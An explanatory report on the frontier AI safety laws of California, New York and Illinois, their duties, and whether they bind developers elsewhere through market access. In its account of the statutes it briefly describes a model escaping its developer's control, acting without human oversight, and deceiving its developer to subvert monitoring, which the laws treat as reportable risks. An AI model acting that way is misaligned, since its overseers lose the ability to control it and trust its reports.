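# Can US state frontier AI laws bind developers in other states and abroad?

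## What the California, New York and Illinois laws require

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law regulating companies that develop the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models. The laws require these companies to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, describe each new model when they release it, and report serious incidents to state officials. Some companies that build large models are based in other US states or abroad, including in China. A state has more power over business within its borders than over what a company does elsewhere, where its power is limited. A company that wants customers in the state may therefore follow its rules even if it is based elsewhere. Whether that is enough to make distant developers comply depends first on what the laws require and which companies they cover.

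California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in December 2025 and substantial amendments to it on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments replaced the 2025 text, so older summaries of the RAISE Act do not describe the current law. Illinois's governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The New York law and most of the Illinois law take effect on 1 January 2027.

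### Frontier models, computing power and open weights

An AI model of this kind consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called weights or parameters. During training, computers run data through the model and gradually change the weights until the outputs improve. The finished weights determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output.

All three laws use the amount of computation in a model's training, measured in FLOPs, to decide which models they cover. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online collection of AI laws, reproduces the enacted text of SB 53. The law defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, produces general output and can be used for a wide range of tasks. Ten thousand chips,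 each performing 10^15 operations a second nonstop, would need almost four months to reach 10^26. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

A developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers and sell access through a website or a programming interface, or it can publish the weights. Anyone with enough hardware can then download, run and alter the published model, called an open-weight model, without the developer's servers. SB 53 has no separate category for open-weight models, but it defines "deploy" broadly. A developer deploys a frontier model when it lets an outsider use, modify or copy the model, or combine it with other programs. Publishing the weights fits that definition at least as well as selling access does.

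### The duties in SB 53

SB 53 sorts developers into two tiers. A frontier developer is any person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are persons under common control, so a small AI laboratory counts as large if its corporate group exceeds that threshold. Developers in the lower tier must produce a short report at each release, report incidents, keep any statements about catastrophic risk truthful and give whistleblowers some protection. Large frontier developers must do more in most of these areas and have further duties, and only they face the law's civil penalties.

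SB 53 was once broader. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing shortly before the bill passed, lists the provisions removed to address opponents' concerns: independent audits starting in 2030, a $100 million revenue threshold, and coverage of foundation models below the computing threshold. The committee's staff called the remaining approach "very light-touch".

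Most of the duties turn on the idea of catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or release of one, will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of three things in that incident:

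- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them, with no meaningful human oversight;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

Because the definition requires a "single incident", many small harms that add up to the same total do not qualify. The definition also excludes risks from information already publicly accessible in similar form, from lawful federal activity, and from combinations with other software in which the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

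A large frontier developer must write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must cover ten topics, among them the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the mitigations the company applies, the use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased weights against theft, and the risks of using a model inside the company, including the risk that the model gets around oversight. The company must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

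The statute sets no minimum content for the answers. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, developers must explain whether and how they assess and manage these risks, but they don't have to meet a particular standard. A weak framework could therefore satisfy the publication duty. The duty to comply gives the provision some force, because breaking a published commitment violates state law.

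The second document is the transparency report, which every frontier developer must publish before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Developers in the lower tier need only list their website, a way to contact them, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large frontier developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and other steps they took under the framework. A system card or model card, the technical description that many developers already publish with a new model, satisfies the duty if it contains this information. Developers may redact trade secrets and information related to cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what they removed and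 why, and keep the full version for five years.

A large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* gives developers and members of the public access to the office's online portal for submitting summaries and incident reports.

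Frontier developers in both tiers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law defines critical safety incidents narrowly, in four categories. Three require actual harm. They are theft of a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury, loss of control over a model that results in death or bodily injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. The fourth requires no harm to people or property. It applies when a model deceives its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

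SB 53 also forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or their management of that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. A statement does not violate the law if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. The law also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel for these reports.

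Under SB 53, only the transparency report is tied to a model's release. The other duties begin with training, or with the company's status as a frontier developer, even if no one outside the company ever uses the model. SB 53 therefore does not make access to the California market the legal trigger for its duties, though that access may well be why a company obeys.

### New York and Illinois beside California

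New York's amended text (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) and Illinois's text (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) repeat most of California's definitions almost word for word. All three use the same catastrophic-risk figures and the same ten framework topics.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended | Illinois: SB 315 |
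|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $500 million, with affiliates | Same | Same |
| Required link with the state | None in the definitions | Model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | None in the definitions; at least partly in Illinois for the disclosure statement |
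| Published framework | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers |
| Transparency report at release | All; fuller for large | All; fuller for large | All; fuller for large, with machine-readable risk summaries |
| Internal-use risk summaries | Large; every three months or other reasonable schedule | Large; same, if the state agrees to the schedule | Large; same, if the state agrees to the schedule |
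| Incident reports | All; 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | All; 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in danger | All; 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in danger |
| Ban on misleading statements | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Large; every year |
| Disclosure statement filed with the state | No | Large; every two years | Large; every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
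| Responsible agency | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |

The largest difference is that Illinois requires a large frontier developer to hire a third party each year to audit its compliance with the framework and transparency duties. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to the unredacted documents and reports on any material deviations and on the company's internal controls. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor checks whether the company followed the law and its own framework, which is narrower than checking whether the model is safe.

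The laws also set different deadlines for reporting critical safety incidents. California allows 15 days from discovery, while Illinois and New York allow 72 hours. In Illinois, the 72 hours begin when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. In New York, they begin either then or when the developer determines that one has occurred. A company subject to all three laws will presumably work to the shortest deadline.

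New York's Department of Financial Services may write rules to implement the RAISE Act and consider further reporting or publication requirements, such as sharing information after an incident. The department has already opened registration for large developers, who must register by 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

In Illinois, the framework and audit requirements start in 2028. The requirements for transparency and incident reports and the ban on misleading statements start in 2027, when the act takes effect. During that first year, a large developer may have little to put in its Illinois risk summaries, because they cover assessments under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. A company that has a framework under California law will already have the material.

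Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the common template amounts to a de facto national standard, but warns that developers still need to plan for differences between the states. The firm seems to be mistaken about one of those differences. It presents Illinois's anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates to the employee and quarterly summaries to directors, as going beyond California's law. California's SB 53 already includes the same channel, with the same intervals.

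The thresholds may also change. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* invited comments until the end of May 2026 on whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. It must consider, among other things, whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify that it does cover them. Outside verification matters for companies that publish little about how they train their models. The legislature would have to act on the recommendations to change the law.

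### What connection with the state each law requires

None of the three laws defines a developer by where it is headquartered, where it was founded or where its computers are. The $500 million threshold is based on total gross revenue, none of which has to come from customers in the state. The laws differ in their provisions on the model and the developer's activity.

SB 53's definitions don't require any link to California. A frontier developer is a person who trains a frontier model anywhere. To deploy is to make the model available to "a third party", who need not be a Californian. Suppose a company in Singapore trains a model there that exceeds the threshold and offers it only to customers in Asia. Read literally, the statute makes that company a frontier developer and requires a transparency report when it releases the model. If its revenue is high enough, it must also produce a framework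 and quarterly summaries.

California's act states no territorial limit, but it does not necessarily cover every frontier developer in the world. Courts may read a limit into it, and its legislative findings refer to benefits for Californians and the California economy. On the other hand, the act is to be construed liberally to achieve its purposes, and AGORA's copy of the text has no clause exempting the company in Singapore.

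In the Illinois General Assembly's text of the bill, Section 18 bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in Illinois, even in part, unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. The sections on frameworks, transparency reports, audits and incidents have no equivalent wording about activity in Illinois. *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill*, a summary by the law firm Freeman Mathis & Gary, mistakenly applies Section 18's wording to the whole bill.

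The legislators wrote an in-state condition into one section and left it out of the others, so they may have meant the others to apply more widely. But then the company in Singapore, if it was large enough, would have to undergo an annual audit and send Illinois a redacted copy of the report, yet would not have to file a statement of its owners and contact details, which is a much lighter duty. A court might find that odd enough to prefer the law firm's reading, even though the firm's summary does not match the words of the act.

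Of the three laws, only New York's has a general scope clause. Section 1425 limits the whole act to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". The act does not cover the company in Singapore, which has no activity and no users in New York. It would apply if any one of the three activities took place even partly in the state, for example if a research team in Manhattan helped to train the model, or if a service accepted customers in New York among many other places.

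The clause applies to the model and does not specify who must be operating it. If the Singapore company published its weights and a bank in New York ran the model on the bank's own machines, the model would be operating in New York even though the developer had done nothing there. The rule on disclosure statements, in New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), instead applies to large frontier developers, which may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a filing. A developer of an open-weight model could argue that it operates nothing in New York. It would have more trouble arguing that it does not deploy the model there, because the definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for copying, and a public download page is open to New Yorkers unless the developer blocks them.

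New York's test applies to each model separately, so a developer can keep a model outside the RAISE Act by neither building it in the state nor letting it run there. For a hosted service, refusing customers in New York may be enough. Under the wording of SB 53, however, withholding the same model from Californians would not release its developer from any duty.

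## The case that a large state market sets rules beyond its borders

A company that earns money in California has a commercial reason to follow California's rules, regardless of how far a court would say SB 53 reaches. In *Trading up*, the political scientist David Vogel (1995) argued that companies build to the standard of a rich, strict market because they want to sell there, and that rules elsewhere then tend to rise towards that standard. He called this the California effect. It depends on market-access leverage, which is a market's power to make outside companies follow its rules because they want to sell there.

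Perkins and Neumayer (2010), in *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, explain why exporters may push governments to tighten their rules, whereas much of the earlier work predicted a race to the bottom in which governments weaken their rules to keep business. When a government bars products that miss its standard, an exporter redesigns its product to keep its sales there. It would then rather make one product for all its markets, because larger production runs cost less per unit. It also gains if its home government adopts the same standard, since rivals that never exported must then redesign their products too. The exporter therefore lobbies for a rule it might once have opposed, and its government can adopt the rule more easily because part of the industry has already adjusted.

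This account has two steps, and either can happen without the other. In the first, which scholars call de facto diffusion, companies apply the strict standard everywhere although only one market requires it. In the second, called de jure diffusion, other governments enact the standard. Only the first step shows a state influencing distant developers through its market alone, because after the second those developers also face another government's law.

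### How California's car standards spread

California began trying to control vehicle pollution statewide in 1957, about a decade before the federal government. Judge Beryl Howell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia traced what followed in a 2026 opinion, *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*. Congress passed its first statute on vehicle emissions in 1965. Manufacturers then faced the prospect of a different standard in every state, and in 1967 Congress barred the states from setting their own. It made an exception for California, which could apply for a waiver if its standards, taken together, protected health and welfare at least as well as the federal ones.

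The first federal standards were largely based on California's. In 1988 California required new cars to carry on-board equipment that diagnoses faults in the emissions system, and Congress required it nationwide two years later. In 1977 Congress also let other states adopt California's standards if they copied them exactly and gave manufacturers two years' notice. By May 2025, 17 states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of them. California's air regulator estimated that the states following California's standards accounted for 39.7% of new light-duty vehicle registrations. Dealers in adopting states could sell a new car only if it was certified to California's standard, so a manufacturer that didn't meet it lost those sales.

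The effect also reached Europe. In a radio interview, WVTF's *The impact of California's environmental regulations ripples across the U.S* (2022), Vogel said that German carmakers asked for stricter European rules because they sold many of their cars in California and had to meet its standards anyway. The interview places this in the 1970s, whereas Perkins and Neumayer describe German pressure on the European Commission in the 1980s. They also cite public alarm about acid rain as a cause, and they refer to the strict American market as a whole. California's influence was therefore one of several forces behind the European rules.

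Much of this history depended on federal permission, which accounts of the California effect often leave out. California needed a waiver for its own standards, and the other states needed the 1977 amendment to copy them. Because Congress allowed only exact copies, manufacturers faced at most two standards in the United States, and each state that copied California's added its whole car market to the share they covered.

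For half a century this permission was fairly secure. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) granted California more than 100 waivers and refused one in full only once. But in February 2025 the agency relabelled three waivers as "rules" and sent them to Congress, which can cancel recently adopted agency rules by a simple majority under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. Congress passed three resolutions cancelling the waivers, and the president signed them on 12 June 2025. According to Jones Day's *Active Battle Over the California Clean Air Act Waiver Continues* (2025), California lost its targets for electric cars (35% of new sales in 2026, rising to 100% in 2035), a similar programme for trucks, and a limit on nitrogen oxides.

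California and ten other states sued the same day. They argue that Congress could not use the fast procedure because a waiver is a decision on one state's application, not a rule, according to Climate Litigation Database's *California v. United States*. At a hearing in February 2026, the judge said that some of the claims face "a significant challenge" because of an earlier appeals-court ruling, according to Law360's *State of California et al v. United States of America et al*. In July 2026, an appeals court ruled only on which trade groups could join the case.

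A second dispute began in June 2026, when the EPA sent Congress four more waivers. On 2 September Howell issued a preliminary injunction against that move. If the administration wins, California will indefinitely lose its power to regulate tailpipe emissions, according to *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules* (Shepardson, 2026). The administration appealed, and on 4 November senior Republican senators asked the appeals court to overturn the ruling (Shepardson, 2026, *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling*).

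SB 53 does not depend on a waiver that a federal agency could send back to Congress, so in that respect California's position is stronger on AI than on cars. But no federal statute makes other states copy SB 53 exactly, and New York and Illinois have already chosen a different deadline for incident reports. SB 53 also does not ban the sale of noncompliant models, whereas the car standards were so hard to ignore because they included a sales ban.

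### Does the effect go beyond cars?

Perkins and Neumayer tested the theory on a large sample of developing countries. Countries that exported more cars and parts to places with strict emission standards tended to have stricter standards themselves, as did countries with more foreign investment in their car industries. These are correlations, though the study counted only trade in the relevant industry and accounted for where the exports went. Earlier statistical studies mostly used a country's total trade and had mixed results.

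Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, examined whether California influenced how much industries in other states spent on reducing pollution between 1977 and 1994. They found "at best a minor role for California". This does not contradict the car evidence, because Vogel's mechanism works through products, and a filter on a factory chimney in Ohio does not help the factory's goods enter California.

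The distinction makes it harder to extend the theory to SB 53, because the law mostly regulates a company's conduct and does not require models to have particular properties. Anyone arguing for a California effect in AI therefore has to show that a developer cannot easily separate its conduct in one market from its conduct in others.

### Bradford's five conditions applied to frontier models

The legal scholar Anu Bradford developed this theory furthest. *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) explained how the European Union (EU) sets standards for companies worldwide without negotiating treaties, and she expanded the argument in a 2020 book of the same name. In *The European Union in a globalised world* (Bradford, 2021), an interview about the book, she said that the theory of the California effect covers market size and economies of scale but leaves out other necessary conditions. She lists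 five conditions, all of which a jurisdiction must meet: a large market, the capacity to regulate, the will to adopt strict rules, targets that cannot move away, and non-divisibility, meaning that companies find it impractical or unprofitable to vary their behaviour between markets. In her view only the EU met all five, so applying them to an American state goes beyond her claim.

California probably meets the first condition. Californians accounted for about one in eight dollars of US consumer spending in 2020, according to WVTF, and New York and Illinois add two more large markets with nearly the same rules. Consumer spending is only a rough guide to AI revenue, much of which comes from businesses. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish two measures of market size. Absolute size affects whether a company stays in a market at all,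 while size relative to other markets affects whether the company extends the strict standard to them. They also expect wider adoption where a few multinational companies dominate, as in frontier AI, because those companies can coordinate on one approach without any of them falling behind its competitors.

The states' capacity to regulate is harder to judge. In California, incident reports go to the emergency services office, which is not a specialist AI regulator. But the laws require fairly little of officials, since developers write their own frameworks and, in Illinois, private auditors will check compliance. The states may have enough capacity to run a disclosure system, but officials would need more expertise to tell a good framework from a poor one.

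SB 53 is a mild law, but it can still have an effect elsewhere if it is stricter than the alternatives in some respects. Most states have no comparable law. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, the EU's AI Act covers far more systems than SB 53, but it has companies submit their safety frameworks privately to regulators, whereas California makes companies publish them. A developer that already complies in Europe would therefore mainly need to add publication and, from 2028, the Illinois audit. Because complying with such a mild rule costs little, the rule can spread easily but may not change much.

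Rules tied to consumers are more likely to meet Bradford's fourth condition than rules on capital, because capital can leave a jurisdiction that regulates it, while Californians will not move to another state to use a chatbot. A developer that moves its headquarters to Texas still needs customers in California. The condition would fail if those customers could easily switch to a capable model from a developer that ignores the law, and downloadable models make this a real possibility.

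### Why a published framework is hard to confine to one state

The fifth condition is the most important in Bradford's theory. She gives several reasons why a company might not divide its conduct between markets. A merger, for example, cannot go ahead in one country and stay blocked in another, so the strictest authority decides for every country. In other cases the technology is hard to separate, separate versions cost too much, or the company wants one reputation worldwide.

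Siegmann and Anderljung apply this to the way developers build AI. They call a change near the start of development, such as different training data, an "early fork", which can force a company to train and maintain two systems. A late fork is much cheaper. Tesla complied with European rules on driver assistance through a software update that reduced its cars' functions in Europe and left cars elsewhere unchanged. Similarly, a developer can have a chatbot tell users in one place that it is an AI without changing the underlying model.

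A frontier model is expensive to train but comparatively cheap to supply to one more customer, so a law that dictated how it was trained would probably affect every market. SB 53 doesn't dictate training, but compliance with it still can't be confined to California, because the developer assesses one model that it offers in many places and publishes the result on a public website.

Siegmann and Anderljung's comparison of costs makes the argument more exact. Suppose a company has already decided to comply in the strict market. It will offer the compliant product elsewhere too if

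R₁ − V₁ > R₂ − V₂ − F − D

On the left, R₁ is the revenue from selling the compliant product elsewhere, and V₁ is the compliance cost that grows with those sales. On the right, R₂ and V₂ are the same quantities for a separate, non-compliant product. F is the fixed cost of meeting the other places' own rules with that second product, and D is the cost of maintaining two versions.

A company that publishes a framework sells the same AI model whether it shows the document to everyone or only to Californians, so R₁ and R₂ are equal unless the publication itself puts buyers off. An additional reader costs nothing, so V₁ is zero. If other places have no rules of their own, V₂ and F are also zero. The company then compares R with R − D, so even a small cost D of hiding the page from people outside California makes one public document the better choice. The same reasoning covers the published transparency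 report and the tests behind it, because the test results do not depend on which state a user lives in.

Other duties in SB 53 are easier to divide by state. A company sends its summaries of risk from internal use to one California office, and they stay confidential. It could limit its anonymous reporting channel to employees in California. It could report an incident to each state by that state's deadline, although one procedure for all three would be simpler.

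Safeguards on the model lie in between. Human review of suspicious requests costs more as the number of users grows, and a filter that refuses too many requests may lose customers. A company might therefore prefer weaker protection outside California. But SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not require the deaths or damage to occur in the state. A company that screened only Californian users would leave most of that risk in place, and its framework would still have to describe its approach to all of it.

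Indivisibility also has a drawback for the states. The comparison above applies to a company that has chosen to stay in the market and obey. But a developer that does not want its rivals or its own government to read about its risk assessments cannot show them to Californians alone, so it has more reason to leave the market or ignore the law. Siegmann and Anderljung doubted in 2022 that European AI rules would have much de facto effect on Chinese technology companies, because most of the dominant ones did not operate abroad and those that did tended to sell separate products there.

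### Who holds this view

Brookings, a research institute in Washington, argues that SB 53 "effectively establishes a national compliance standard" because companies are unlikely to keep different safety practices in different states. It also expects the law to serve as a template for federal and international rules. The same article states that no current model reaches the law's computing threshold, which would mean the standard does not yet bind anyone. But *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) reports that by October 2025 outside analysts already put a few models above the threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI.

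Singer and Phillips-Robins, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, credit California with "huge influence over national, and even global, AI policy". They say SB 53 could become a blueprint for other governments, perhaps including Congress. A few months earlier, in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the governor requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote that California's governance could "set a trailblazing example with worldwide impact". They also recommended aligning standards across jurisdictions to spare developers a patchwork of rules. The two assessments are not independent, because Scott Singer was a lead writer of both and Carnegie's president co-led the California study.

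Much of this support concerns the second step, in which other governments copy the law. Siegmann and Anderljung likewise raise the possibility of a "California Effect" on federal AI rules. They find that lobbying by companies that already comply has often spread American and Californian regulation, but they know of only one EU measure that spread this way.

These writers also explain California's influence differently from Vogel. Brookings expects a national standard because most major AI companies operate in California, and Singer and Phillips-Robins point out that the companies are based there. Both arguments depend on where developers are, and would hold even if Californians bought very little AI. Neither is a reason to expect a company to comply if its only connection with the state is its customers.

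### What the view predicts

Developers' behaviour can test the market-access theory, but a safety framework on a company's website is weak evidence by itself, because it may predate the law and so cannot be assumed to result from it. Brookings notes that much of SB 53 turns into law what the major companies already said they did. The evidence would be stronger if a company with no offices in California and no earlier framework published one after the law took effect and gave access to the market as the reason.

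If the theory is right, later evidence should show the following:

- Developers that sell in California apply one framework to a model wherever they offer it, and do not write a separate version for Californians.
- Among companies based elsewhere, those with large sales in the three states comply more often than similar companies with few sales there. If compliance instead follows the location of offices and staff, market access is not the main cause.
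- Few developers block customers in California, New York or Illinois to avoid the laws.
- Where a duty is hard to divide, companies adopt the strictest state's version for their whole business. Where it is easy to divide, differences between states persist.
- Companies that already comply ask other legislatures and Congress for the same rules, and the laws that follow resemble California's.

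## The case that the laws bind mainly companies already within reach

Developers may be obeying SB 53 because their offices, staff and assets are in California. If so, their compliance is poor evidence that a company with only customers there would obey too. Sceptics of the market-access theory also argue that SB 53 requires so little that a foreign company could comply without becoming safer, and that a company can avoid a state's rules by keeping its product out of the state. Different people make these arguments, and some of them support the law.

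### Power over companies based in the state

University of Minnesota law professor Alan Rozenshtein made the first argument to Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025). He accepted that California could legally regulate the companies, but he called its power over them "more of an accident of where they chose to develop". He thought Congress was the more natural body to decide, because the way OpenAI or Anthropic builds its next model affects people in Minnesota as much as people in California.

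AI companies are concentrated in California. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* attributes the state's "unique leverage" to its being home to 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies. Tran (2025), in *Governing Frontier AI*, expects SB 53 to influence companies' practices nationwide because most frontier developers have their headquarters in California and do substantial business there. Having headquarters in the state and doing business there are separate causes, and we can't tell which one matters from the behaviour of companies that do both.

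A state's power over a resident company doesn't depend on the company's sales there. California could take a resident developer to court in San Francisco, question its employees and collect a fine from its bank account even if no Californian used its models. A state can use access to its market as leverage only over a company that would lose something by leaving.

OpenAI's restructuring shows what a state can obtain from a company based there. In 2025 OpenAI, whose parent is a nonprofit, wanted to turn its profit-making arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. California's attorney general supervises nonprofits that hold charitable assets in the state, so he could have challenged the plan. In a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI agreed to keep its headquarters in California, give 21 days' notice before moving it,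 and meet regularly with his office. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board kept its authority to halt a model's release even when the company's risk thresholds would allow the release. SB 53 does not require any developer to have such a committee.

The attorney general told Fortune (2025) that he had secured "a commitment that OpenAI will remain right here in California". The memorandum makes a weaker promise, subject to the directors' duties under Delaware law. He got these terms through charity law, which would give him no power over an ordinary company in Beijing with customers in Los Angeles.

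A resident company also has influence over the state. Governor Gavin Newsom has repeatedly warned against alienating a lucrative industry centred in California, according to the Daily Journal. A company that only sells into the state would take few jobs with it if it left. California may therefore be well placed to enforce strict rules on its own AI companies but reluctant to pass them.

### What each kind of power predicts

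Suppose a developer in Paris has many paying users in California but no office, employee or bank account there. On the market-access theory, it complies if its profit from Californians exceeds the cost of complying. The sceptics expect it to comply only if the state can penalise it. Frankenreiter points out in *Cost-Based California Effects* (2022) that a jurisdiction may be unable to enforce its laws against a company with no presence or assets in its territory. Other US states must generally enforce a California judgment, but foreign courts can often refuse. The sceptics' argument is therefore much stronger for a developer in Paris than for one in Texas.

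Unlike the car standards, SB 53 includes no sales ban, so the Paris developer could ignore it and keep selling, at the risk of a fine. The New York and Illinois laws come closer to the car standards because a large frontier developer may not deploy a frontier model in either state without filing a disclosure statement.

Suppose a company moves from San Francisco to Austin and keeps its Californian customers. The market-access theory predicts no change in its behaviour. If location is the deciding factor, the company would take California's rules less seriously after the move, though perhaps only a little less while it remains in the United States.

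Politicians and companies argued over this in 2024, when Wiener proposed SB 1047, a stricter bill that Newsom vetoed. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Representative Zoe Lofgren warned that companies might "incorporate in other jurisdictions or simply not release models in California". OpenAI (2024) repeated the warning and predicted that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state. Wiener replied that leaving made no sense, because the bill would apply to any company doing business in California, according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*.

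A company that moves its offices out of a state escapes much of the state's power over residents but remains exposed through its sales there. If it instead stays and withholds its models from the state, it gives up those sales while its offices and staff remain within the state's reach. Changing only its place of incorporation would leave both its sales and its offices in the state. OpenAI, for example, already has Delaware charters but operates from San Francisco. OpenAI promised to keep its headquarters in California four weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, but that is weak evidence against the warnings, because the company needed the attorney general's cooperation at the time and SB 53 had dropped the liability for harm that made SB 1047 so contentious.

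The Illinois law will provide better evidence from 2028. Its annual audit is the most demanding duty in the three laws, and Illinois has no power over a developer merely because the developer is headquartered in California. If Californian companies pay for the audits, the location of their headquarters can't explain why. It would still be unclear whether the law can bind foreign developers, because Chinese courts, for example, don't have to enforce Illinois judgments as Californian courts generally must.

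### Complying without becoming safer

Even a foreign company that obeys SB 53 may change very little. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (November 2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) calls the law a good first step but objects that it sets no minimum standard for a developer's commitments. In ARI's example, a company could write that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it does not consider them important. SB 53 also would not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it found in a model already in use. ARI wants stronger rules and is not arguing that California lacks influence.

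A company can also drop a commitment by publishing an updated policy. The law gives companies 30 days to publish a material change and its justification, so the public may not learn of the change until a month later.

Wiener largely confirmed this reading on the podcast. He said that a company that has decided to have no safety policy must disclose that, and that he expected few or none to do so because of the public reaction. The statute is a little stricter for large developers than he suggested. Their frameworks must cover ten topics, so a one-line admission would probably fail, although a candid account of doing very little on each topic might pass. Public reaction also puts much less pressure on a company whose main customers are outside the United States and never read the framework than on one that sells to cautious American businesses.

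Most of the documents were not new for the leading American developers. Before the law passed, Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* noted that most of these companies already published safety policies and model cards, though inconsistently. Tran sees more effect on companies that had lagged, such as xAI, which critics had faulted for opaque safety testing.

Supporters of the law reply that it makes a company follow what it publishes. Singer and Phillips-Robins explain that a large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation if it fails to meet its reporting obligations or makes false or misleading statements. ARI itself grants that the law holds developers to their own commitments. A foreign company therefore can't lawfully publish a framework for Californian readers and ignore it in its home country.

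A developer can, however, publish a modest framework and keep to it. The penalties may encourage this, because each specific promise gives the attorney general something to sue over. The duty to comply makes the published commitments more credible but not more ambitious. A truthful account of weak precautions still has some value, since customers, researchers and other governments can criticise the precautions or choose a different product.

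It is also hard to check from a distance whether a developer is telling the truth. SB 53 provides no systematic verification. According to ARI, its enforcement therefore depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions, and may reach only fairly egregious cases. An engineer in Hangzhou has little reason to rely on California's whistleblower protections. The Illinois audits should help from 2028, but they won't raise the standards companies set for themselves.

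ARI preferred New York's RAISE Act as the legislature had passed it. That version required companies to have reasonable safeguards and to avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. The March 2026 amendments replaced it with a text close to California's, which removed most of the difference between the two states' laws.

### Keeping a product out of one state

A company that doesn't want to comply can withhold its product from the state, as several technology companies have done in response to other state laws. Google withheld two AI features of its photo service in Texas and Illinois, one for searching pictures by asking questions and one for editing them, according to Engadget's *Google's Ask Photos feature isn't available in Texas and Illinois*. Google did not confirm the reason, but both features use facial recognition to group pictures, both states restrict the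 collection of facial data, and Google had recently paid $1.4 billion to settle a Texas privacy case. The editing feature reportedly remained available in web browsers and on iPhones but not on Google's own Pixel phones, according to PetaPixel's *The Conversational Photo Editing Tool on Google Photos is Illegal* (2025), so Google could apparently vary the service by device as well as by state.

Amazon divided its market even more finely, keeping a facial-recognition feature for its Ring home cameras out of Illinois, Texas and the city of Portland, Oregon, according to EFF, a digital rights group. Texas and Illinois are large markets, so size alone does not deter a company from withholding one feature. But Google and Amazon could both still sell the rest of the product in the places where they withheld a feature, so these cases are weak evidence of what a developer would do if its whole product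 were the model.

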